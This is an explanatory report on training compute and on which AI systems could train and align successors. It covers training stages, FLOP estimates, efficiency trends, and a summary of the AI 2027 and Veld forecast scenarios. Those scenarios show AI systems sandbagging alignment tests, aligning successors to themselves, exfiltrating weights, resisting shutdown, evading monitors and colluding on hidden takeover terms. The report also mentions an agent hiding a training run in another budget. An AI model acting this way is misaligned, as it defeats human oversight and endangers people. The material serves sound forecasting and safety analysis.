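# Access to training compute and which AI systems can train and align their successors

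## What do "successor", "training compute" and "access" mean?

Developers make AI models by running very large calculations on specialised chips. "Compute" means both the calculations, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication), and the chips that perform them. Who can use those chips has become a question in AI safety because AI systems now do part of AI research. They write and debug code, propose experiments and analyse results, as Burtsev notes in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Some of that work goes into the systems that will replace them.

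An AI system that can do such research can shape the next system only if training and test jobs run on its behalf. Even a sound design for a better model does not produce a new system until chips carry out the training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, hands a growing share of its development work to AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it expects this trend, "given enough compute", to lead towards a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help. It adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

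Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the research yields better AI. The word "self" is slightly misleading, because Burtsev treats the loop as a property of a whole research operation, including its people, laboratories, chips and tests. He writes the loop's feedback gain as g = χa. Here a is how much a more capable AI would raise research productivity if nothing downstream got in the way, and χ is the share of that gain, from 0 to 1, that survives review, experiments and training and reaches a working successor. A highly autonomous AI researcher can still have a low χ if its ideas fail evaluation or never make it into a trained system. A shortage of chips for experiments can also keep χ low. The model is theoretical, and its numerical scenarios are illustrations.

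A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design, train or test, and that its developers intend to be more capable than the earlier one. How much the earlier system can contribute depends on which parts of the development process it has access to.

### How a model is made, and where the compute goes

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and the chips can run the model or train it further. Training compute is the compute used to set the weights, at any stage of training.

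Pretraining starts from random weights. The model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) expresses this formally as finding the weights θ that maximise the average, over the training texts, of the sum of log P<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub><t</sub>), where x<sub>t</sub> is a token and x<sub><t</sub> is everything before it in the text. Pretraining takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model with broad knowledge, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to any specific application.

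A mistake in pretraining is expensive, so developers first run tests at a smaller scale. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which documents six openly released models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), settled its main choices this way. It fitted a rule across model sizes for how large a step the training algorithm should take at each adjustment, and it chose its mixture of training text by predicting how models trained on different mixtures would score at full scale. Such runs use experiment compute, which is compute for trials that test an idea before or alongside the final training run. These trials affect the finished model's weights only through the decisions they inform.

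After pretraining, the K2 Team continued with the same objective on better-chosen text and longer documents, a stage it calls mid-training. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the behaviour its developers want, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, something scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL separately in five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning, using a program to check the outcome of each attempt. It then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and used fine-tuning to fix the remaining gaps.

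Much of the compute in RL can go to running the model rather than adjusting its weights. In the more compute-intensive of the two RL stages that *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes, generating attempts took more than four-fifths of the time of a typical training step. The compute used to generate them still counts as training compute because its purpose is to set the weights. RL in that project used about five times as many chip-hours as the other training steps combined, but the developers were continuing the pretraining of an existing model, so this ratio is weak evidence about models trained from scratch.

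It is no longer obvious which stage of training uses the most compute. For the K2-Horizon models it was pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) rates post-training as only moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026, mostly from Google DeepMind) says that over the past year mid-training and post-training have started to match and overtake pretraining, a general remark about the field that names no model. Recipes differ between developers and change quickly, so all three accounts may be right about the models they cover. In any case, it would be a mistake to use "training compute" to mean only pretraining compute.

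Developers keep testing the unfinished model on benchmarks and deliberately difficult cases, and use the results to change the data or the training. Running a model takes inference compute, whether for testing, serving customers or research. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and context (the text it is processing). One set of weights can be used for as many instances as the available chips can run.

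Instances that do research are a form of labour, which raises the question of how far labour can replace compute. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. Here, it is the percentage by which a laboratory minimising its costs would raise its ratio of labour to compute if compute became 1 per cent more expensive relative to research labour. If the elasticity is below one, adding researchers to a fixed stock of chips eventually stops helping, because the pace of progress approaches a ceiling. If it is one or higher, there is no such ceiling.

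The researchers can respond to a shortage of chips by raising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Genewein and colleagues measure it as the compute needed to reach a set level of performance. A method that halves the compute needed has the same effect on reaching that level as doubling the number of chips.

### Four kinds of successor

Developers can start a new model at several points in this process, and the starting point determines how much compute they need and what the model inherits from its predecessor.

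The shortest route to a successor is to fine-tune a copy of an existing model. Fine-tuning trains the existing weights on further examples, so the copy keeps most of what the earlier model knew and any habits the new examples don't change. Some fine-tuning uses a thousand examples, while the largest K2-Horizon model was fine-tuned on about 330 billion tokens, still only about 2 per cent of the number used in its pretraining. An earlier AI system can write or choose the examples.

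Distillation trains a smaller model, the "student", to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* notes that this can work without the teacher's weights, so even a closed model can be distilled. It also notes that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the best available capability. A distilled model is therefore a successor only in a weaker sense, though it may be far better than earlier models of its size, and the same chips can run many more instances of it than of the teacher.

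New reinforcement learning also starts from existing weights, and it can go beyond imitation because nobody has to write out a correct solution in advance, as long as there is a way to recognise one. An earlier AI system might contribute the tasks, the practice environments or the scoring, and whoever controls the scoring has considerable influence over what the new model learns to do. The amount of compute needed depends on the number and length of the attempts that training requires.

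A model pretrained afresh starts from random weights, and its makers can give it a new architecture, which existing weights would often not fit. It inherits nothing directly from its predecessor's weights, but the predecessor can still influence it through its design, code and training text. The influence through training text can be large. For example, about 10 trillion of the tokens used to pretrain the K2-Horizon models are synthetic, meaning that software generated them. Pretraining afresh also requires all the later stages, so these routes overlap in practice, and the model may go through fine-tuning, RL and distillation before anyone uses it.

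Fine-tuning and new RL both require the model's weights, or at least a service that trains them on request. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own or rented machines and let outsiders send questions and receive answers. Training also requires chips, so a person or an AI system that has an excellent model's weights but nowhere to train it is not much closer to producing a successor.

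### Three kinds of access

Access to compute is the practical ability to have a job run on chips. Ownership is the most secure form of access, because a company that owns its chips and the building that houses them can decide day to day what they run, within the law and its contracts. No AI system owns chips today. They belong to companies, governments, universities and private individuals.

AI systems usually need someone's permission to use training compute, and so do many of the companies that build them. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some developers pretrain on their own chips while others use those of a specialised provider. An AI agent at one of these companies can start a training job because somebody gave it an account, a budget and some rules. The permission might cover a single job that an engineer has read and approved, or it might be a standing allowance that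 the agent can use for whatever experiments look promising. A standing allowance gives the agent much more influence over what comes next. The developer can withdraw either kind of permission, and if it rents its chips, the provider can cut off both the developer and the agent.

Use without permission covers any job that runs against the owner's wishes or outside what the owner allowed. A thief can get compute this way with a stolen password. An AI agent with a legitimate account could do so by hiding its own training run in a budget meant for something else. This counts as access for as long as the job runs, whatever the contract says.

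An AI system's access to training compute is different from the compute it runs on. A popular model may use an enormous number of chips to answer customers' questions even though none of its instances can start a training job. The company controls that inference compute, and none of it trains a successor unless the company reassigns it.

### More capable, and aligned to whom

The ability to make a successor more capable is separate from the ability to align it, even though both use the same chips and often the same stage of training. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes RL as the stage that fits a model to human values and preferences and also strengthens its mathematics and tool use. A team can improve a model's mathematics and still give it the wrong values. An AI system that took over the team's work could fail in the same way and produce a much stronger successor with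 goals that nobody, including the earlier system, chose.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match those that some party intends. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses the document in training them. A model that fitted the description would be aligned to Anthropic's intentions, which may differ from those of its users or of a government. The party can also be an AI system. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a fictional system called Agent-4 sets out to align its successor to itself rather than to its developer's written specification. If it succeeded, the successor would be aligned to Agent-4 and misaligned to the developer. The claim that an AI system "solved alignment" for its successor is therefore ambiguous unless it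 specifies whose intentions the successor matches.

Forecasts often simplify further by assuming that all instances of an AI system share one set of goals, act together and draw on one stock of compute. This is the single-actor assumption. *AI 2027* comes close to it by using the name "Agent-4" for the whole collective of copies, not for any one copy, but real instances can have different instructions and permissions.

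## How does compute decide the outcome in published scenarios?

Two forecasts written as stories follow an AI system that tries to choose its successor's goals: *AI 2027* (April 2025) and *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026, mostly by Steven Veld). Both rest on stated assumptions and a good deal of guesswork, so neither is evidence about what will happen. They are useful here because writing them meant deciding, month by month, who could run what on which chips.

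### Agent-4 and its developer's chips

The leading developer in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By August 2027 it has 20 per cent of the world's AI-relevant compute, and China has 10 per cent. Chinese hackers stole the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February, and the main Chinese developer, DeepCent, has been training it further and using it for research since. DeepCent still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, which *AI 2027* attributes mainly to DeepCent's shortage of compute.

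Running AI researchers takes only a small part of OpenBrain's chips. In March 2027, 6 per cent of its compute budget is enough to run about 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human thinking speed. Together they match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, but they make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September, after a training run that uses a large part of OpenBrain's chips for about three weeks. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is then about 50 times faster than humans alone could manage. This speedup is modest for so much labour because OpenBrain lacks the compute to run enough experiments. AI 2027 assumes that above a multiplier of about 25, an AI can speed up progress further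 only by choosing experiments better than any human could. It describes these figures as highly uncertain.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain will let its AI system Agent-4 design the next system, Agent-5, and will supply the chips to train it, as long as Agent-4 appears aligned to the company's intentions. Agent-4 plans to align Agent-5 to itself and not to the Spec, the company's written specification. It doesn't try to escape the data centre because that would put this plan at risk. *AI 2027* acknowledges that Agent-4 might choose to escape after all, since copies outside would no longer need human approval to act.

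OpenBrain then catches Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the model without noise had been deliberately doing them badly. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to.

### One committee vote, two endings

A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending it votes 6–4 to continue, and Agent-4 keeps its chips. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed on aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4. To check this work, OpenBrain has roughly ten human alignment researchers with access to the project, and many copies of Agent-3 whose judgement those researchers can't rely on. Agent-4 doesn't need to hide most of its work, because research on aligning Agent-5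 to Agent-4 looks much like research on aligning Agent-5 to the Spec.

Agent-4 succeeds, and OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies of Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4. OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable monitor, so the obsolete Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's compute in practice. It still needs the authorities' permission for high-level decisions, but it almost always gets it. In this ending, nearly everyone dies in 2030.

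In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate, questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another, and shuts the system down. It then uses its chips to train Safer-1, which starts from Agent-2's pretraining and reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up.

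OpenBrain overcomes this difficulty with more compute. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to sell OpenBrain most of the compute of the five trailing American companies. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times China's share. It now has enough compute to train many models that turn out misaligned to the Spec, read their reasoning to see what went wrong, and change the training method. This produces Safer-2, which is aligned to the Spec, and then Safer-3, which multiplies the pace of research by 200, while DeepCent's model multiplies it by 150.

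A committee chooses between the two endings of AI 2027, and the result would reverse if two members changed their minds. Compute instead affects how much OpenBrain loses by being cautious. The company can give up its best model and recover only because the government gives it competitors' chips.

### An AI that loses its hosts

Veld's scenario makes two main changes to this story. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government reacts more competently and that AI persuasion plays a larger part.

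OpenBrain devotes 3 per cent of its compute to safety and Elaris devotes 7 per cent. NeuroMorph raises its share from 4 to 9 per cent after its model removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, killing four patients. Part of the extra compute goes to probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris uses NeuroMorph's research to train its own model, Elara-3, which turns out to be mostly aligned to its developer. All these percentages are assumptions, and Veld does not calculate how much compute Elara-3's alignment needed.

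Agent-4 predicts that OpenBrain may detect its plans. It could copy its own weights out of the company, but it keeps this as a last resort because it would then have little compute, no alibi and no powerful ally. A better option is to let Chinese hackers steal the weights, which it does. At DeepCent, an AI called Deep-1 already writes the training code and decides which experiments to run, and it is also misaligned to its developer. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades DeepCent's monitoring and agrees to cooperate. Soon hundreds of thousands of instances of the two AIs are working throughout DeepCent's research. Agent-4 owns no chips in either country, but it now influences what a second developer trains. With its help, Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

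Within weeks, Agent-4 loses both its hosts, OpenBrain and DeepCent. A whistleblower leaks the evidence against it, and after Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, the President orders OpenBrain to shut down every running instance of Agent-4. DeepCent freezes its copies too, because it worries about sabotage and needs Agent-4 less now that Deep-2 is nearly as capable. Just before this, Agent-4 sends its weights to a few cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud providers, which leaves it in roughly the position it had wanted to avoid.

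Meanwhile Deep-2's progress has put the United States behind China. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has already absorbed NeuroMorph. Over 300,000 automated researchers now work on improving Elara-3, and 20 per cent of the compute (the company's in the story, the nation's in Veld's summary) goes to alignment and control. By December the United States has narrowly regained the lead. According to Veld's commentary, the country's compute advantage lets Elara-3 catch up with and eventually surpass both Agent-4 and Deep-2. Compute affects the outcome more here than anywhere else in either scenario. Elara-3 starts as the weaker AI and wins the race because a government trusts it and gives it a rival's chips.

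Agent-4 needs new hosts and looks for them among governments, which hold most of the compute and power in this story. On 5 November it publishes its weights and writes to leaders in several dozen countries, offering to make them equal to the United States. The United States responds with sanctions and offers to let countries share 15 per cent of its AI compute, and fine-tune Elara-3 on it, if they allow inspectors into their large data centres. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4, partly because the American offer would leave them dependent on Washington.

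These hosts give Agent-4 influence and a way into military systems, but they don't have enough chips to keep up with the United States. In the story, Agent-4 never uses their chips to train a stronger version of itself. Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent, and they expect to fall behind if they wait.

After Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3 and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. Under the resulting deal, Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 holds 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Veld justifies giving Deep-2 twice Agent-4's share on the grounds that Deep-2 has more compute and the trust of a Chinese leadership far stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts. Compute can't explain Elara-3's share. Elara-3 and the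 Americans would probably win a war, but they accept a quarter because they are far less willing than the other two AIs to risk one.

### Consensus-1, a successor that rivals design together

Each party to this deal would gain by breaking it as soon as it became strong enough. To prevent that, the three AIs jointly design a more powerful one, Consensus-1, which is publicly meant to enforce an arms-control treaty on AI but is also secretly designed to enforce the division of space.

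Consensus-1 can do this only if it runs on most of the world's AI chips. The plan is to manufacture new chips that can run nothing else, which takes nearly a year. Until then, the treaty depends on crude measures that inspectors can check by sight. Governments switch off about 90 per cent of AI compute and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Without those cables, the chips can answer questions but can't train a model. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden compute below 5 per cent of the total. Only 13 per cent of AI compute had been serving ordinary users, so they suffer less than the size of the shutdown suggests, but companies still ration access and the economy is in disarray. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

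The AIs trust Consensus-1 because they designed it, though even they are only fairly sure that it has the goals they intended. The governments have much less evidence about its goals. Veld gives three reasons why their leaders still accept it: they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, they are too outmatched to get a credible commitment from the AIs, and their main alternative is war. The White House at least knows about the secret terms, because Elara-3 has reported the negotiations, but China's leaders do not. They have the chips but no reliable way to find out what the AI running on them will do, and they later lose power when Deep-2 and Agent-4 betray them.

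In both endings of *AI 2027*, AIs jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1. In the race ending, its designers are Agent-5 and a Chinese AI, both misaligned with their developers, and it kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, one designer is Safer-4, which is aligned with its American overseers, and people survive and prosper. The stronger side also takes most of space in that ending, whereas in Veld's version the weaker pair takes three-quarters of it.

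Veld borrowed the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He first tried one ending without it and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect a real feature of the world or his own lack of imagination. Either way, his scenario doesn't independently support the idea.

### Gaps in the stories, and the pace of events so far

AI Futures Project closes each period of Veld's scenario with a diagram that has a box for each company, sized by the compute it owns in FLOP per month. Each AI also has a box, sized by how much it could speed up AI research relative to progress in 2025 and coloured by how well aligned it is to its developer. The company boxes show who owns the compute, which often isn't what matters. For example, OpenBrain owns the same chips before and after the order to stop Agent-4, even though the order completely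 changes Agent-4's situation. The boxes also don't show how each company divides its compute between the AI's research, the people checking that research, and paying customers.

One reader of the scenario made a related objection, that Veld never explains how resources pass from companies, which grow by attracting investment and public support, to AIs that control those resources directly. Another reader replied that this happens when an AI commands enough military force to stop others taking its resources. This criterion is sensible, but the AIs in Veld's story seem not to meet it when they make their deal, given their own 10 per cent estimate. Deep-1 is supposedly running DeepCent, yet the company can freeze its ally's copies simply by deciding to.

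*AI 2027* explains more fully how an AI gains control, as people delegate more and more to Agent-5. Even there, in December 2027, humans could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried. The scenario gives much less detail on how Agent-5 would go from using chips with permission to keeping them after losing that permission, and a great deal depends on that step.

*AI 2027* describes everything after 2026 in its scenario as much less grounded, and says capabilities could grow up to five times slower or faster in 2027 than it depicts. It also says Agent-4 could very plausibly go uncaught. Veld isn't sure that inspectors could recognise a disguised copy of Agent-4, and he finds a collapse of the treaty as plausible as its success. He wrote the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks Veld's scenario is a bit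 too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs. He suggests that the United States might simply have kept racing and won everything. In that case, its lead in compute would have mattered even more.

Early in 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. The group's view has since changed a great deal. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, discussed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If METR is right,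 the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The two judgements are hard to compare, because the first averages many predictions about 2025 and the second depends on one rough estimate for one company. Neither is evidence about what an AI like Agent-4 would want, or about who would let it use their chips. Still, Lifland and colleagues all now expect that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development, there will be an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), found that many other people revised their forecasts after METR's report, while many remained sceptical.

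## How much compute does it take to train a successor?

The shares of compute in these scenarios mean little until one knows the size of a training run. For pretraining, engineers estimate it with a short rule:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, so training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the calculation for those models includes only the parameters in use.

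The rule is much less useful for reinforcement learning, where the model writes the text it learns from. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, but the algorithm may discard many of the model's attempts without learning from them. A FLOP count also understates the chip time, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes text than when it processes existing text in bulk. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their top speed in pretraining and considerably less in reinforcement learning.

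Synthetic data causes a different error. If a small model trains on text generated by a large model, the rule leaves out the compute used to train the large model and to generate the text.

Developers seldom publish all the numbers needed to apply the rule. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, estimates compute from a model's size and the amount of training text where it can, and otherwise from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Even the estimates it labels "confident" could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

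### Grok 4 as a worked example

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in July 2026 was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Epoch estimates that the run used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. This is about 40 per cent of the top speed of an H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. Dividing the total by this speed gives 1.25 × 10<sup>12</sup> seconds of work for a single chip, or about 14.5 million chip-days. The run would take 145 days on 100,000 chips and about 40 years on 1,000.

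Epoch AI separately estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (about 10 million chip-days), cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. By this estimate, 1,000 chips would need 28 years rather than 40, which is still too long to be practical.

The largest training runs today probably use more compute than Grok 4's did. Compute for training frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about ten times as much as Grok 4. No published estimate confirms this, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

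Even Grok 4's training run is no longer large for a leading company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI could use all of it on one job, it could complete the 14.5 million chip-days of Grok 4's run in a little over eight days.

In a year, a thousand chips perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is within the range that Epoch AI gives for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price, that year would cost about $17.5 million. An AI system with this much compute could in principle train a model from scratch, but the model would be far smaller than the current leaders, and training it would leave no compute for experiments.

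### The final run is a small part of the bill

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models that the company released or announced. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

The estimate relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors and on informed guesses about each run. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the sample, Epoch assumes that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of around $400 million, which is probably most of the total for final runs. Even if the run cost twice as much, the final runs' share would still be under a fifth.

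Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu used the filings to estimate how much went to final training runs. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models. These figures are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people wait for results or fix failed jobs.

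Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. They can do this by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying a rival's model or training on its output. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

More recent figures are much larger but less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, but the filing does not separate the three. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, about 20 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run.

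A growing part of these budgets goes to AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to support the AI 2027 scenario, projects that the leading company will eventually use 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers, 35 per cent for their experiments and another 20 per cent for synthetic data.

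The compute used in the final training run is therefore a poor estimate of what an AI system would need to produce a successor. If the system worked as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about ten times as much. If it had only enough chips for the final run, it would have to copy a recipe that somebody else had tested or risk all its compute on an untested one.

### Which kinds of successor are cheap?

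Fine-tuning can take very little compute. By the rule of six, training a model with 100 billion parameters once on a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each takes 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. One chip could do that much arithmetic in 25 minutes, although a model of this size needs several chips just to hold its weights. Larger updates can take much more. Epoch AI assumed that the models OpenAI built on GPT-4o, such as one that generates images, took anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-4o itself.

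If Epoch's assumptions are right, new reinforcement learning (RL) turned GPT-4o into much stronger systems with a fraction of the compute used to train it originally. Epoch assumed that OpenAI made its first reasoning models, the o-series, from GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, using 1 to 30 per cent as much compute as the underlying model took. RL doesn't necessarily continue to need so little compute. xAI said that it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*.

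An early example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute, according to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter. The 3 per cent excludes the compute already used to train BERT. Developers can also distil rivals' models. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

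The table below compares some of these cases. The ranges for OpenAI's models come from Epoch's low and high estimates, and the times assume the same chip speed as the Grok 4 example. RL would take longer than shown because it uses chips less efficiently.

| Kind of successor | Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 100 billion parameters, one million tokens | 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Seconds, plus setting up |
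| New RL on an existing model | o-series, on top of GPT-4o | 10<sup>23</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 days to 14 months |
| Small model, distilled or not | GPT-4o mini | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> | 1 to 10 months |
| Model pretrained afresh | GPT-4o | 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 months to 4 years |
| Largest known model, all stages | Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 40 years |

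An AI system with 1,000 chips and its own weights has enough compute to fine-tune a copy of itself, put the copy through some RL, or distil a small model. It does not have enough for a new pretraining run on the scale of the current leaders. With this little compute, new RL is the most promising way to produce a more capable successor, because it can improve on the original without repeating the pretraining.

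### How fast does the threshold fall?

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls as algorithms and training data improve. Researchers often account for this with "effective compute", the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Anson Ho's essay in Epoch AI's newsletter collects several. Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 3 per year in 2024, and Ho and a different group of colleagues found a factor of 6 in 2025. Aaron Scher's median estimate, also from 2025, is 16, and his overall guess is 20. Ho's best guess in the essay is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

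If the compute requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log r years to fall tenfold. The last column of the next table shows how long after Grok 4 a developer with 1,000 H100s could match it in one year of training, which requires a 40-fold fall.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Tenfold fall | Grok 4 on 1,000 chips in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
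| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| Scher (2025) | 16 to 20 | 0.8 years | 1.2 to 1.3 years |

The disagreement is even larger than these figures show. The 95 per cent interval around the 2024 estimate runs from 1.5 to 64, and at 64 a tenfold fall would take less than seven months.

Part of the problem is a lack of data. An estimate requires the training compute, release date and capability of many models. Developers often keep the compute secret, and the leading models soon score so highly on any one benchmark that their scores no longer show which is more capable.

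The methods differ too. Scher picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute needed to reach it at different dates. This is simple, but each trend line is based on only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by an implausible factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million.

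Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once, so their results depend on the model's assumptions. Ho admits that one of his papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The estimates also differ in how much post-training they cover. The 2024 estimate leaves it out, and the later ones capture it only in part because developers publish so little about it. Benchmark scores can also overstate progress if developers train their models to do well on them. Ho still thinks "several times per year" is about right because different approaches give estimates in that range.

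### Gains that only large developers get

Efficiency may not improve at the same yearly rate for everyone, because the gain from a better algorithm can depend on how much compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, using small models of both types trained with varying amounts of compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Extending the trends for both architectures to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

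On this account, most of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The many other improvements added little. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall tenfold in 5.7 years for a small developer and in 2.5 years for a large one, even with access to the same published research.

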